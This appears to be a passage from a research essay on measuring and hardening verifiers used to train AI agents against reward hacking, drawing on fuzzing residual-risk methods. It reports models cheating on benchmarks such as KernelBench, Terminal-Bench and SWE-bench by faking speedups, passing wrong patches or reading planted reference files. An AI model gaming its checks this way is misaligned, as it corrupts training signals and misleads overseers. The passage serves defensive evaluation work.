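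Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In one example, AFL fuzzed an image library for 12 hours and tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. It had taken 447 paths through the program exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447/63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below one in a million. A first crash would count as a new discovery, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of discovering anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recommend the estimate when a search has found no errors but some risk remains.

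This bound holds only if an undiscovered exploit would count as a new class. Böhme classified each input by its path and by whether it crashed. For a verifier, an oracle's verdict would have to replace the crash. If inputs were classified by path alone, a wrong response could share a class with a correct one, as happened with the first-number checker. Böhme also notes that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer could generate. A low estimate for a fuzzer's mutations therefore doesn't bound the chance that a policy will write an exploit.

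Agent tasks add a complication because one attempt can contain many unusual actions. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe the same problem in software. In their example, one of the first 100 runs enters a rarely used part of a program and executes about 1,000 new blocks of code. Counting blocks that appear only once gives a "probability" of 1,021/100, or 10.21. Counting the runs that contain at least one such block gives 3/100. For an agent, the equivalent is to count attempts that contain a unique action rather than the unique actions themselves.

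### When the searcher adapts

These bounds assume that every try comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because each input it saves changes what it tries next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for an unchanging fuzzer substantially underestimate the risk for a fuzzer that adapts. An engineer who relied on them might end a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

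Estimators meant for adaptive fuzzers are also inaccurate. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two typically overestimated it, by factors of about 30 and 70. Overestimating is safer, but overestimates that large give little help in deciding when to stop fuzzing.

A policy in training changes too. Suppose it starts with an exploit rate of one in a million. If the rate stayed the same, a run of 400 steps and 204,800 rollouts would contain 0.2 exploits on average. If the rate rose tenfold after every 100 steps, the run would contain about 57. The rate could begin to rise before any exploit had earned a reward, for example if training made the policy write shorter responses or made it more likely to edit files. Samples taken before training therefore bound the exploit rate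 only for the starting policy. A developer can sample again at later checkpoints, but each new bound applies only to the policy at that checkpoint.

### Running the repairs

A developer can more easily check whether a repair blocks a known exploit, by running the exploit against the repaired verifier. Rajan did this for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for which a language model had written new tests to block wrong patches. A useful test must accept the gold patch and reject the exploit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, so adding any of them to a verifier would make it reject the correct fix. Some of them imported code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

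A language-model judge then labeled each test by whether it blocked its exploit. When the tests weren't checked against the gold patch, the judge labeled 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was. Discarding tests that failed on the gold patch helped, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases Rajan could check, each time because both the exploit and the correct fix passed the test.

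Two faults in Rajan's own software had also hidden failures without raising an error. Because of a mix-up between files, several repair runs targeted 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed. When only parts of a patch fitted, another script applied those parts and ran the tests anyway. The first version of Rajan's paper had relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

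Rajan later required every repair to pass both checks. Of 324 patches that models had judged to be wrong fixes in one public training set, 290 now fail a test that the reference passes. This is good evidence that the tests block those 290 patches, but it does not show how many other wrong patches would pass.

Extensive human repair can leave exploits too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once with access to the tests. It hacked 23 of the 100. Rajan didn't run the same attack on the earlier version, so the repair may have removed many exploits.

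### Verifiers that reject too much

A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues accidentally came close to building one on KernelBench. They accepted a repair to the verifier if the reference solution still passed, but that solution didn't use PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, which many legitimate solutions need. The check therefore missed repairs that broke this method, and the final verifier rejected every legitimate solution from both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

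The researchers then had a model relax two of the defenses. The final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's legitimate solutions and 92% of Opus's, while still blocking all the attacks. The same change to the version from round five had a very different effect:

| Verifier after round five | Gemini's attacks without hints | Gemini's legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| As the loop left it | 0% accepted | 0% accepted |
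| With the defenses relaxed | 61% accepted | 98% accepted |

The zero in the first row reflected a broken verifier that rejected honest and dishonest work alike.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. On Terminal-Bench, the earlier loop reduced the pass rate for legitimate attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked for a repair to a statistical model, and new tests compared the submitted calculation with a reference. The tests blocked programs that faked a successful fit but also rejected solutions that had changed the formula for a good reason.

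The gates in the newer loop are meant to prevent such losses. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three, the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Opus's attack success rate with the source also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%, so attack rates alone would have made the worse procedure, the one without gates, look better.

Replaying stored solutions checks only that the verifier still accepts the approaches those solutions use. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, because the repair left out a file that the new program needed. A verifier that accepts all 11 could still be rejecting up to 24% of legitimate solutions, according to the formula for failed attacks.

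Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a verifier has to accept both or reject both unless someone redesigns the environment.

### Planted exploits as a known answer

Nobody knows how many natural errors a search has missed, but a developer can plant errors and count how many the search finds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses planted exploits to measure how often models cheat. Each of its 89 environments contains an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, and monitoring software logs every access to them.

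The log is reliable evidence that an agent opened a file, but not that it cheated. When the prompt contained no warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that included a full reference implementation, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The benchmark counts this as a hack, although the note in the folder only explained what the files were for and did not forbid reading them. The log also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so the measured rates could be higher or lower than the true rates of cheating.

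The results depend on which exploit the researchers plant. They also ran four of the models on another benchmark, where passing requires special treatment of tests that contradict the instructions. Of these four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the other benchmark. A developer who tests a search only with planted files could similarly overestimate how well the search would find a loose numerical tolerance.

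Planted errors could still reveal a poor search. If an auditor finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the search has missed a fifth of them. If the same search also finds eight natural errors, a simple estimate is ten natural errors in all, but this assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The LAVA-M benchmark did not meet this condition, because its planted bugs all depended on the same kind of value. A better test would plant several kinds of error modeled on real ones, and hide their number and location from the people or models doing the search.

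### What a hardening report should state

People make several different claims when they call a verifier hardened, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The known exploits no longer work | Someone ran each exploit on the old and new versions, and the report counts distinct causes, not attacks |
| Attackers succeed less often | Fresh attacks on the final version, with the attacker, its access and its number of attempts stated, and several independent hardening runs |
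| The repairs stop new kinds of exploit | Attacks from whole classes of exploit that played no part in the repairs |
| Legitimate solutions still pass | Replays of varied solutions and new attempts by solvers that have not seen the verifier |
| This policy is unlikely to find an exploit | Samples from the policy before and during training, an oracle's verdict on each accepted response, and an upper bound |
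| Training will produce a better model | Paired training runs on the old and new verifiers |

Ray's stricter verifiers removed false positives from the same generated cases that had exposed them, which supports only the claim about known exploits. Zeng and colleagues provide much better evidence that attackers succeed less often, because they name the attackers, vary their access and attack the final versions afresh. But they report only one final version for each configuration of the loop, and a second run could differ substantially. When they removed the step that attempts the task again, a check meant to protect legitimate solutions, the success rate of Opus's attacks with access to the source rose from 63.1% to 73.2%, and part of that increase may be chance.

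Their evidence about new kinds of exploit is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, the loop ran without the eight strategies that the researchers later gave attackers as hints. But all eight interfere with software that the verifier uses, so they have nearly the same cause, and separation alone blocked most of them. On KernelBench, the hints came from exploits found in preliminary hardening runs, so they don't test whether the repairs work on new kinds of exploit.

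A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, decided which rewarded attacks were hacks, and it was also one of the attackers. Comparing outputs with a reference solution's, as Rajan did, would be more reliable where possible.

Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work. Li and colleagues trained policies against their original and repaired language-model judges, but comparable evidence for agent environments is missing.

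A report can also set its standard in advance. Before the experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang decided to accept a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points, and the upper limit of 0.75 points met that standard. A developer could choose a maximum exploit rate before testing, calculate how many failures are needed to support it, and report the verifier as untested at that level if the budget runs out first.

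### One claim rewritten

Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench results could easily lead to a headline such as "Automated hardening reduced reward hacking on KernelBench to zero." This leaves out the attacker's access and the small number of attempts. It also leaves out the definition of success, which required a reported speedup of at least ten. A false threefold speedup would not have counted, although a policy rewarded for speed could still benefit from it. The same data support a longer claim:

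GPT-5.6-Terra hardened the verifiers of 53 KernelBench tasks. Claude Opus 5 then tried three times per task to get a reported speedup of at least tenfold by cheating, without hints or access to the verifier's source. All 159 attempts failed, whereas 93.1% succeeded before hardening, so its average success rate under these conditions is probably below 1.9%. With access to the source, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and on 47 of the 53 tasks. Its legitimate attempts passed 98.1% of the time after hardening, compared with 98.7% before. A language model judged which rewarded attacks were hacks. The effect of the hardening on a policy in training is unknown.
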